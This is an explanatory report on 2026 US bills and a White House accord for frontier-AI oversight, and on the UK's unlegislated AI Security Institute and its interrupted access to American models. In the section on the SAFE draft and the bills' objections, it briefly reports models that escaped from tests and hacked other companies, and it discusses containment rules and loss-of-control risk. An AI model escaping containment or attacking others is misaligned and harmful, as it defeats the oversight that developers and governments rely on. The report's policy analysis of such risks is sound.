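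The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Officials would have to prove the risk to a court, and evaluators would not need a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that provision because the wording was "not precise enough".

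Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. The events of June support that argument, since the administration acted against Anthropic's models without first proving anything to a court. If the draft's procedure had been the only one available, officials would have needed evidence that a weakness in the safeguards threatened an imminent catastrophe. But the episode also gave Anthropic a fair reason to want a court involved, since experts later objected that other companies' models had the same weakness.

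### The White House accord

The administration chose a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (*What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter, 2026). The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, later set deadlines for the accord's commitments.

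Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors before those standards are ready.

A company that missed a deadline would break a promise to the President but not a law. It might still hesitate, given how the administration had treated Anthropic in June. In September, before the accord, Schiff had argued that independent monitors inside AI companies were a promising idea but that only legislation could make every company accept them (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

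| | Who evaluates models | What the government could block |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Private verifiers | Dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Any advanced model that lacks approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government staff inside companies | Models that the Commerce Secretary finds unacceptably dangerous |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered private evaluators, whom developers may pay | Models that officials show a court pose an imminent catastrophic risk |
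| White House accord | Companies' own safety teams and outside auditors | Nothing |

### Where the technical capacity would be

Only the SAFE draft would clearly build up the state's own ability to test frontier models. Under the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, the government would decide what happened to a model, but private firms would employ the people who had examined it. The regulator would still need some experts of its own to tell a good verifier from a bad one. It would need fewer under Anthropic's draft, because the Commerce Department would only register evaluators. Under the accord, the companies and the auditors they hire would have the new expertise.

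Private verifiers can pay more than the government, and a new administration could not dismiss their staff. In *What They're Saying*, a release from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, praised the July FRONTIER Act as a way to build capacity quickly "beyond exec branch scrambles". Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verifiers, argued in the same release that a competitive market could keep up with a technology that changes faster than the law.

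But verifiers would compete for a handful of very large clients. The Institute for Security and Technology counted roughly five frontier developers and suggested that government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. An administration could also license weak verifiers or ignore what good ones found, and the government would then have few experts of its own who could show that the administration was wrong.

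### The case for the bills, and the objections

The sponsors of the SAFE draft argue mainly that companies should not police themselves. Jacobs pointed to models that had escaped from tests and hacked other companies (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy made a more conservative case that developers should show they have "done their homework" before a powerful system goes into wide use, and that Utah should be free to set its own safeguards.

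Industry groups had already objected to milder proposals. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, said that the June draft's audits and data-sharing rules could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That objection would apply more strongly to the SAFE draft, since government staff would work inside the companies. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, welcomed the July FRONTIER Act because it relied on audits and disclosure "rather than micromanaging model development". A limit on how fast a company may improve its models is much closer to the micromanagement he was glad the bill avoided.

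Others think the bills do too little. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE draft the strongest of the three but call its 18-month delay its biggest problem. The government would need time to recruit evaluators and write standards, but a developer could release several generations of models during the delay.

Approval before release would also have done little to prevent the summer's incidents, because the models caused harm during tests. The SAFE draft addresses this risk better, since it covers models before companies use them internally and would put government staff on site. But a model could still escape during testing, so the containment rules Subramanyam requested may matter as much as any power to block a release.

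### Prospects in December

Neither the MONITOR Act nor the SAFE draft has had time to go through a committee, and this Congress ends on 3 January. In October some Democrats feared that Republicans would use the weeks after the election to push through their own bill. One possibility was a reported bill by John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, but Hashim and Irwin thought a deal on it was far off.

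Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to take over Congress in January. Democrats would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto, and Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three texts. The six companies in the White House accord are therefore due to hire their auditors before Congress can vote on whether such auditors need a licence.

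## The UK's promised bill, from 2024 to July 2026

In Britain, the government itself promised a law. Labour won a large majority in the July 2024 election, so it could expect to pass almost any bill it introduced. Between the campaign and January 2025, Labour politicians made several differently worded promises to legislate on frontier AI, only some of which covered the institute. Keir Starmer's government had not introduced the bill when he left office as Prime Minister in July 2026.

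### What Labour promised

In its election manifesto, quoted by Computer Weekly, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The sentence did not mention the institute or specify who would enforce the rules.

Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, had gone further before it, though it is not clear how far. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reported that he had said Labour would put the institute on "a statutory footing" and make developers release their safety data. Sarah Olney, a Liberal Democrat MP, later quoted him at greater length in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025), where he first mentions the voluntary codes on frontier AI and then says, "We would put it on a statutory footing". He may therefore have meant the codes rather than the institute. Binding codes would have put obligations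 on companies, whereas a law for the institute might only have secured its existence.

The King's Speech of 17 July 2024 was more tentative than the manifesto. Ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models (UK government, *The King's Speech 2024*, 2024). For many other promises, the official text names a bill in brackets, such as the Employment Rights Bill, but it names none for AI. The programme contained more than 35 new bills, and Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) reported that the government had "stopped short of proposing any specific laws" on AI. According to Nover's *From Sunak to Starmer*, the government had planned to include an AI bill but pulled it at the last minute without saying why.

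Nine days later Kyle made the first clear promise about the institute. In a written statement, published as UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), he said the planned law would place it "on a statutory footing, providing it with a permanent remit". The law would apply only to the few developers of the most powerful models and would add no new rules for businesses that only used AI. Kyle said he would "shortly" launch a consultation on the proposals.

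In November 2024, Kyle told a Financial Times conference that the bill would make developers' voluntary agreements on testing legally binding and would also turn the institute into an arm's-length body. This would give it "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens", according to the newspaper's report, which Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle* reproduced. The Financial Times and Tech Monitor both reported that he intended to legislate within the next year, but they differed on the parliamentary timetable. Tech Monitor took him to mean the current session of Parliament, which was expected to last about a year, while the Financial Times referred to the current parliament, which could run until 2029.

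Kyle also tried to reassure developers that the law would require little more of them than they already did. Computing reported that the bill would deal only with the most advanced models and would not become a sprawling "Christmas tree bill". In December, according to *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law* (Hersey, 2024), he told lawmakers that conditions on safety testing would not become stricter once the voluntary framework became law.

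The last of these promises came on 13 January 2025, when the government responded to a plan for AI and economic growth by Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur. Clifford had recommended that ministers keep supporting and expanding the institute. Ministers agreed, and the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) added that the government "intends to establish AISI as a statutory body" and would consult on legislation to protect the country from the critical risks of the next generation of models. The government set spring 2025 as the delivery date for the whole recommendation.

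That same month ministers told the Commons science committee that a statutory footing would strengthen the institute's "voluntary collaboration role" with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). They also promised binding rules for the companies. The government thus seems to have planned to bind developers by law while the institute continued to work with them by agreement.

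| Promise | Legal existence and duties | Money | Independence | Powers over companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifesto, 2024 | No | No | No | Yes |
| King's Speech, 17 July 2024 | No | No | No | Yes, but only to "seek" them |
| Kyle's written statement, 26 July 2024 | Yes, with a permanent remit | No | No | Yes |
| Kyle's conference speech, November 2024 | Only by implication | No | Yes, as an arm's-length body | Yes, by making existing agreements binding |
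| Response to the Clifford plan, 13 January 2025 | Yes, as a statutory body | Left to Spending Reviews | No | To be settled after consultation |

None of these promises would have guaranteed the institute's funding in law. Only Kyle's speech offered it independence, and he could have delivered at least part of that without an act of Parliament, because some arm's-length bodies have no statutory basis. The lack of a bill therefore does not fully explain why the institute stayed inside his department.

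### Waiting for Washington

President Trump returned to office a week after the January response. By late February 2025 the British government had delayed the bill until the summer at the earliest, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*. Ministers wanted to align with the new American administration and feared a backlash from it.

These reasons came from unnamed sources, who disagreed about how far the bill had progressed. A senior Labour source told the Guardian that ministers still had "no hard proposals" for what the law would contain. Another source said that officials had prepared a bill before Christmas, but that ministers were reluctant to introduce it because it might make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Both may have been right, if officials had written a draft that ministers had never agreed to. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for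 AI Right*, from the former Labour prime minister's think tank, the Tony Blair Institute, also described the government as drafting a bill, with the same two aims that Kyle had given in November.

Britain also moved closer to American policy that month, when both governments declined to sign a pledge on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at an AI summit in Paris. In March, TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* linked this to the delayed bill and the institute's new name.

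### The new name

Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute was being renamed the AI Security Institute. In a statement to Parliament, which a minister repeated in the Lords, he presented the change as part of "safeguarding Britain's national security", according to the UK Parliament record.

Kyle (2025) gave a fuller explanation ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee. He wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which his department would handle through other programmes. He had set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office. He also warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from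 people misusing them, so loss of human control remained part of the institute's work.

The 2023 founding paper had listed bias among the harms to society that the institute would test for, so Kyle had narrowed the institute's mission as well as renaming it, both without a vote in Parliament. The American Commerce Secretary did much the same in June, but the new American mission statement did not mention loss of control, which Kyle had kept as part of the British institute's work.

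The letter also shows how little independence the institute had. Three months after promising to put it at arm's length, Kyle wrote that he had "instructed the Institute to take a leading role" in testing models from any source, open or closed. The instruction was reasonable, but a minister who can give it can also tell the institute not to test a certain developer's models. A law setting out the institute's remit might have required him to ask Parliament before dropping work on bias, depending on how tightly it was worded. The "permanent remit to enhance the safety of AI" that he had promised in July 2024 would probably have been loose enough to allow the change.

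### A wider bill

In June 2025 the government delayed the bill by at least another year. The Guardian reported that Kyle now planned to introduce a broader bill, covering copyright as well as safety, in the next session of Parliament. Tech Monitor, relaying the story, said the King's Speech opening that session might not take place until May 2026.

This time the government's reason was that AI companies and the creative industries needed a settlement on copyright. Musicians, writers and publishers were campaigning against government plans to let companies train models on copyrighted work unless its owners opted out. The House of Lords was already in a standoff with ministers over the issue in debates on a separate data bill. A government source told the Guardian that ministers thought they could use the AI bill to settle the copyright question. The same report also cited the older reasons,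 saying that ministers had held back the narrow bill to stay aligned with the United States and to avoid driving companies away.

This was close to the Christmas tree bill that Kyle had ruled out a few months before. It also meant that the institute had to wait for legal status until musicians and AI companies settled an argument unrelated to testing models for dangerous abilities. A year later in Congress, Jay Obernolte did the opposite. He moved the American institute's legal basis out of a draft that also dealt with state law and into a smaller bill, which cleared its committee within a week. Neither approach had produced a law by the end of 2026.

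### A year of questions in Parliament

After June 2025 it became hard to get ministers to say whether the January promise still stood. On 10 July an MP asked whether the technology secretary planned to give the institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied eight days later without saying yes or no. She wrote in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) that most AI systems "should be regulated at the point of use" by existing regulators. Under this approach, the medicines regulator would deal with AI in medical devices and the financial regulator with AI in banks, but no one would regulate the underlying models themselves.

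The policy was not new, and nobody had thought it ruled out a law on frontier developers. Kyle had said in July 2024 that his bill would cover the developers of the most powerful models and not the users of AI, so the bill and the policy were compatible. Lord Vallance, the science minister, said in the summer of 2025 that the government remained "committed to bringing forward AI legislation". But Clark had been asked about frontier models and the institute, and answered with a policy on other areas of AI.

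Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September. Olney urged her to use the change to deliver the bill, and said the department had produced neither a bill nor a consultation and had set no date for either. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* called the period "a year of drift".

On 14 October a member of the Lords asked whether ministers planned to give the institute binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra's reply of 28 October, published by UK Parliament, described the institute's research and repeated the same sentence about the point of use. She added only that the government was "committed to ensuring the UK is prepared for the changes AI will bring".

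In a Lords debate on 17 November, the minister said she could not "confirm the timing of any such Bill", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). When a peer asked whether the talks on copyright would be meaningless without a bill, she answered that it would be premature to decide the "nature or timing of legislation" until the talks were complete. With that answer, the government publicly confirmed that copyright was delaying at least part of the decision. In December, Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025), citing Politico, reported that Kendall had all but confirmed there would be no AI bill.

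By then the government was more interested in other AI laws. Kendall told a committee on 3 December that chatbots might need new legislation, because Parliament had drafted the Online Safety Act before they became common (Hersey, 2025, *UK could need specific AI chatbot regulation, tech minister tells lawmakers*). In a written answer of 19 January 2026, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the government did "not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary sessions", but also announced that it would make "nudification" apps a criminal offence. Ministers also took powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content.

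Ministers did find time in Parliament for AI, but they used it for harms that had already reached the public, such as sexual deepfakes, which the manifesto had also promised to ban. It is harder to get a law into a crowded legislative programme when it addresses harms that a testing institute has only predicted.

### The King's Speech of May 2026 and the lapsed plans

The next King's Speech, in May 2026, contained no AI bill, although Kyle had promised the wider bill for that session. The government had by then been postponing the legislation for nearly two years.

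On 20 May the Liberal Democrat technology spokesperson asked in the Commons, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?" Narayan replied that ministers had delivered 75% of their AI action plan, according to Hansard. Narayan did not mention the statutory body that the government had promised in its response to the plan.

Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP and former minister, asked in the same session whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. She said the institute's pre-release tests had not stopped xAI's chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. Narayan answered that many of those images were already illegal and that there were "ongoing conversations on further policy".

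In September 2026 the Guardian reported that ministers had begun work on plans to require testing before release, but that the plans had lapsed in the last months of Starmer's government. Compulsory testing would have fulfilled the main part of the manifesto promise, because developers could no longer have refused the institute access. The report suggests that the bland answers of 2025 and 2026 hid disagreement, or at least indecision, about whether to legislate.

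The reason the work stopped is less certain. Labour was by then in what the Liberal Democrat spokesperson called its "latest internal drama", and Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as Prime Minister in July. A government that expects a new leader within weeks tends to avoid starting difficult bills. But ministers' older worries about Washington and investment would have applied equally to compulsory testing, and may have been enough to stop it even without a change of leader.

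| Date | What happened to the bill | Reason given in public | Reason reported by unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Left out of the King's Speech as a named bill | None | None |
| February 2025 | Delayed to the summer at the earliest | None | Alignment with the United States; fear of deterring AI companies |
| June 2025 | Delayed to the next session and widened | Copyright should be part of it | The same as in February |
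| July to November 2025 | No commitment on timing | Existing regulators should deal with most AI; copyright talks were unfinished | None |
| May 2026 | Left out of the King's Speech | Existing rules and the institute's work | None |

### How the institute fared without a law

The institute grew during these delays. That is awkward for anyone who thinks that it needed a statute to build up technical capacity.

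The institute's first money came from Sunak's £100 million for the Taskforce. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in 2023 that with this money Britain was "investing more than any other nation" in the safety of advanced AI. The Conservatives had promised steady funding for the rest of the decade, on conditions, but Labour left the amount to its Spending Reviews, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years. According to a comparison by the Associated Press, the institute's annual budget by November 2026 was about eight times the $10 million that Congress gave its American counterpart, which would be roughly $80 million.

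Before Labour came to power, the institute went from having one official with experience of frontier models to more than 30 technical researchers in under a year. Kyle added the criminal misuse team in 2025.

The institute's access to models also widened. In 2023 three companies had pledged to let the British team test their systems. By November 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others, the minister told the Lords. In 2026 it was the only body outside the United States to which Anthropic gave early access to its Mythos models, according to *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026). Narayan told MPs that the institute was one of the few organisations to have worked with all the frontier companies before they released their models. Cavanaugh and Singer also credited it with helping to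 create a British industry in AI assurance, which checks that AI systems work as they should and employs more than 12,500 people.

The institute had also survived a change of governing party. Labour kept it after replacing the Conservatives in July 2024, but cancelled an £800 million supercomputer at Edinburgh University that the Conservatives had approved. Kyle defended the cancellation by saying that his predecessors had never set aside the money and that "you can't cut something that doesn't exist". Neither project had a statute of its own. The institute seems to have fared better because it was already running, with staff, a budget and results, while the supercomputer was still only planned.

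All of this fits with the two institutes' first budgets, which depended more on political interest than on legal form. It would be hard to argue from these two cases that a testing institute's strength comes from having a statute.

The UK's experience is weaker evidence on whether a statute would protect an institute. Sunak had wanted Britain to lead on AI safety, and Starmer wanted an AI industry that the public would trust, so both had a use for the institute. No British prime minister had yet come to power hostile to it, or under pressure to make large cuts in the department that housed it. The US institute faced a harder test in January 2025, when the president revoked the order behind it. The UK institute's budget grew, but this gave it no right to see any company's model. Its access still depended on the companies and, as became clear in the summer of 2026, on the US government.

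The promise of a law may have encouraged developers to cooperate. While Kyle was telling them that a bill would only write their existing commitments into law, a company that refused to cooperate risked provoking something stricter. This is speculation, because companies also had other reasons to take part, including free testing by experts. If it is right, ministers would have weakened the incentive each time they postponed the bill.

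### The case for waiting

The government's defence was that the voluntary system worked. Kyle said in November 2024 that the testing agreement was "working, it's a good code", even as he announced a law to replace it. Narayan made the same case in May 2026, citing a capable institute, a growing assurance industry, and regulators who already dealt with AI in their own fields. On this view, a law would have added risk for little gain, since the main developers were handing over their models without one.

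Ministers also worried about investment. Computing noted that Britain's electricity prices, already among the highest in the world, made data centres expensive to run. TechRepublic cited a Microsoft report which found that a five-year delay in rolling out AI could cost the country more than £150 billion. In the Lords debate of November 2025, a peer who advised small AI companies blamed the European Union's AI Act for a 20% fall in new AI firms there and for compliance costs of up to €500,000 a year for high-risk systems.

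These figures are of little use in judging the bill Kyle had described, because it would have covered a few very large developers and not the small firms and ordinary users who bear most of the costs in such estimates. Microsoft also sells AI and has an interest in a fast rollout. The worry about American retaliation is more serious. Nearly all the companies the bill would have covered were American, and a British law could not have stopped their government from restricting what they shared with Britain.

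A subtler objection is that a law might have damaged the institute. Developers had been frank with it because it could not punish them. If the institute, or a regulator closely linked to it, could fine a company for what its tests revealed, the company might share as little as the law allowed. Britain had avoided this problem by having no regulator. The House bills in Congress tried to solve it by banning the use of companies' information against them, but the ban had serious drawbacks.

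### The case against waiting

Oli Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, took the last objection seriously but thought it justified having two bodies rather than doing nothing. Ritchie, who has co-written a history of British AI regulation, would keep the institute as a scientific adviser and set up a separate regulator, with strict limits on what the two could share. He pointed out that the institute already keeps companies' secrets from the competition and communications regulators, and that financial services solved a similar problem decades ago.

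He also doubted that the voluntary system would last. Companies get a useful service from the institute for free, and its report on Mythos stressed the model's abilities as much as its risks, which did not hurt Anthropic's reputation. As models become more dangerous, the arrangement becomes less favourable to developers. A company whose tests reveal a new danger may become easier to sue for negligence, because it can no longer say that it did not know. Ritchie compared the institute to a fire alarm in a building without sprinklers, because it can warn a company and advise ministers but cannot make anyone act on a warning.

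His argument is hypothetical, and the main developers had kept cooperating up to mid-2026. But a government that waits to legislate until a developer refuses to cooperate would need at least several months to pass an act, and frontier companies release new models more often than that.

Others wanted the institute itself to become the regulator. Olney called for a statutory footing together with "the regulatory powers necessary" to deal with the most advanced systems. The campaign group ControlAI set out a far more ambitious version in ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. The institute would issue three kinds of licence:

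- a training licence for any model that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order;
- a licence for data centres and cloud companies above a certain computing speed, which would have to track their hardware and check who their customers were;
- an application licence for developers who built on a licensed model.

It would also forbid AI systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks or improve other AI systems, and a new board could order a model shut down. ControlAI cited the government's January 2025 promise in support, but ministers had promised only a statutory body. The plan would have turned a research institute that companies worked with voluntarily into a regulator that could shut them down, making companies less frank with it, as the bill's critics feared. It would also have kept the new regulator under the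 technology department, which seems inconsistent with the group's demand for independence.

Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, objected to the delay for different reasons. On 4 June 2026 he asked the Lords to end the government's "wait-and-see, voluntary, partial, piecemeal approach", according to Hansard (2026). He thought investors and inventors needed clear rules as much as citizens did. The bill he wanted would have covered AI in every sector, making it much broader than the one Labour had promised.

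Public opinion favoured a law. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two research bodies, 88% of people thought the government should be able to stop AI products that posed severe risks. Ritchie cited a December 2025 poll in which 89% wanted an independent AI regulator. Respondents gave up nothing by answering this way, and their answers do not show that AI would decide their vote, which may be why the government felt able to ignore them.

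The critics disagreed about what the institute should become, and the government's reasons for delay applied mostly to obligations on companies. Neither had much bearing on the more modest promise to give the institute legal existence and a permanent remit. A bill of a few clauses could have done that without settling copyright or imposing anything on American developers. But whenever ministers described their plans in detail, they put the institute's statutory basis in the same bill as the rules for companies, so delays to the rules held up both.

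## The 2026 interruption of the UK institute's model access and the renewed calls for a law

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Prime Minister in July 2026 and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the British institute from the start. In September the institute lost early access to a leading American model, and the White House then asked two companies not to give the institute their new models. Parliament had no vote on any of this. By November a Commons committee was calling for the powers over AI companies that Starmer's government had promised but never introduced.

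### A new home without an act

A British prime minister can merge and break up departments without an act of Parliament. Burnham put business and science into a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, but brought AI policy closer to himself. By September his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was writing to Parliament from the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates government.

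The institute seems to have moved with him. When Anthropic released a model that month without submitting it to the institute, the comment came from the Cabinet Office, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). But Jones still called the institute a directorate of the old department, as did the institute's own website on 30 November, on the page where its directors published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The Cabinet Office therefore probably has political charge of the institute, but the institute's formal position is unclear.

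A statute would probably not have prevented the move. British acts usually give duties to "the Secretary of State" without specifying which one, so ministers can often transfer a statutory body's work between departments too. But an act would have ensured that the institute kept its duties when it moved. Without one, Burnham chose to keep the institute and to begin relying on its advice.

### How the institute lost access to new models

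The first sign of trouble was an American export-control order in June against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the order covered any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States". On its face, that included almost everyone who tested models for the British government. In July, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

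On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards than its public models and is available only to approved organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic did not give the British institute access before release, which Jones described as the first time the company had bypassed the institute. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that similar American organisations did get access.

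Anthropic announced that only a set of US organisations could use the model for now. The company was working with the US government to add more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". The Cabinet Office said only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

The institute still had access to OpenAI's most advanced model, Astra, which it tested in the same week. OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity ability as "critical".

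On 22 September Burnham met President Trump at the United Nations in New York. That day Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them.

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the request. According to Politico's sources, the request came from the office of Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior administration official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the models went to partners. The official said the request was justified "because they're American companies" and that it had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

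A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September. Both companies refused to comment, and the White House did not respond to questions. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model.

The request ended as informally as it had begun. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give Britain early access. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story on the report carried by the Straits Times, described the change as a softening of the American stance on international safety work. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

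### What remains unconfirmed

Seventeen days passed between the Politico and Telegraph reports, but the interruption may have lasted longer. On 1 September, 40 days before the Telegraph's report, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without British testing. Nobody has published the request or said when the White House first made it.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request. The company's announcement mentioned coordination with the US government, which suggests that officials had some part in the decision. But the Financial Times described Anthropic as declining to submit the model, and the company has not publicly explained its reasons. This affects the case for a law, because Parliament could overcome a company's reluctance much more easily than an instruction from Washington.

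The American official's claim of a consistent policy is hard to check. The institute's test of Astra in early September seems to contradict it, unless American agencies had already finished reviewing that model. It is also uncertain whether OpenAI complied with the request. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to the models launched on 22 September, but neither company confirmed that it had withheld them.

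The reports also differ on what the White House wanted. Politico described a ban on sharing models until American tests were complete. That ban could end before a model's release, so it would have delayed the institute's work. Reuters, summarizing the Telegraph's story, said the administration had asked companies not to share models before release, which would have ended the institute's pre-release testing of American models.

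The reason for the reversal is unknown. Burnham may have raised the matter with Trump, the companies may have objected, or American agencies may have finished their reviews. It is also unclear whether Anthropic gave the institute Mythos 5.1 afterwards. The Telegraph reported what developers were free to do, but they had no duty to do it.

The loss of access was more serious for Mythos 5.1 than for Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 models. Mythos 5.1 was not on sale to the public, so the institute could not test it at all without Anthropic's approval. The institute could examine the other models as an ordinary customer once they were on sale, although too late for the developer to fix a problem before launch.

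### Whether a British law could have compelled access

If Starmer's government had passed its promised bill in 2025, and the act had required frontier developers to give the institute each new model before release, British authorities could have enforced it only where they could reach a company's people, property or customers, even though Parliament can legislate for companies anywhere in the world. Companies based in the United States and China make most of the leading models, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) describes as beyond "the UK's jurisdictional reach".

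OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in London and sell to British customers, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in the city. Parliament has already used such links to regulate foreign platforms in the Online Safety Act 2023, which allows fines of up to 10% of a platform's worldwide revenue. An act on model access could have worked in the same way, but its strength would have depended on how the American government responded.

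The September intervention was a request, and no report mentions a legal order behind it. An act would have helped most against a request, because a company with a duty under British law to give the institute access could have replied that it was not free to agree. The White House would then have had to give way or issue an order, and it might have hesitated to tell American companies openly to break an ally's law.

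Even so, the companies might have done as the White House wished. The administration had intervened over models from both of them in June, and they needed its goodwill for later releases. They might have judged a British fine less damaging than another dispute with the administration.

The June directive shows how quickly the administration could issue an order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* noted that the government had not published the directive, so outsiders could not check its legal basis. Anthropic still obeyed it immediately. Breaking American export controls can be a crime, and a company based in California would almost certainly obey the government that could prosecute its executives.

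An order like June's would also have ruled out a compromise in which British officials travelled to San Francisco and tested the model on the company's own computers, because it covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers to consider whether they needed controls based on their users' nationality.

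Parliament would have had to decide what a British act required when the two countries' laws conflicted. An exemption for companies under a foreign order would have let the US government suspend the British duty whenever it liked, but without one, Britain would have punished companies for obeying their own government. Britain has a similar power to block compliance with foreign demands. Under the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, ministers can forbid people in the country from giving certain commercial documents to foreign authorities.

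Parliament could instead have barred companies from selling a model in Britain until the institute had tested it. Officials would not have needed to seize anything abroad, since a company that refused access would lose British customers. But Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the condition would not have applied to the one model that Anthropic is known to have withheld.

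The condition would have applied to general products such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Their developers could have defied the White House, given up British sales, or, most likely, launched in Britain after the American review. If the dispute had lasted as long as the press reports suggest, British customers would have waited a few weeks for the new models.

A delay of a few weeks might be justified to make sure that the institute had tested a dangerous model before people in Britain could use it. A delayed launch would also cost the companies money, giving them a reason to press American officials to finish quickly. But the delay would also create security risks. Businesses use models with strong cyber skills to find flaws in their own software, and British hospitals and banks would be without them while attackers abroad might not be. The delay also would not keep the model out of the country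 completely, since some people would reach it through foreign accounts.

Small fines under a new law would have become a routine expense for large AI developers. Very large ones might have persuaded a developer to leave the British market, or provoked the American retaliation that Starmer's ministers had feared. Someone in government would also have had to decide whether to impose a fine. Imposing one in late September would have meant punishing a leading American company for cooperating with Trump, in the same week that Burnham met him.

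The promised law would therefore have worked best against a company that withheld a model for its own reasons. It would have given a company willing to share its model a legal excuse to resist a White House request, but would have done little against an order from the US government. The narrower promise to make the institute a statutory body would not have affected access, because a permanent institute can be refused a model just as easily.

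A more modest duty might have been easier to enforce. Parliament could have required any frontier developer with a British business to tell the institute when it was about to release a new model and whether another government had restricted access to it. An American order might have forbidden even that disclosure, but an American request would have been less likely to. Ministers would then have had a dated record of who was blocking access and could have raised it directly with Washington. An agreement between the two governments would address the cause of the September dispute better than a fine on Anthropic.

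### The calls for a law in the autumn

The first new bill of the season was a private member's bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, was due to present the UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September, according to Jones. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, which would outlaw work on superintelligent AI in Britain and require ministers to monitor and limit systems that might lead to it. Because most frontier companies do their main work elsewhere, the ban would least affect the developers whose models the institute most wants to test. Few private member's bills become law without the government's support.

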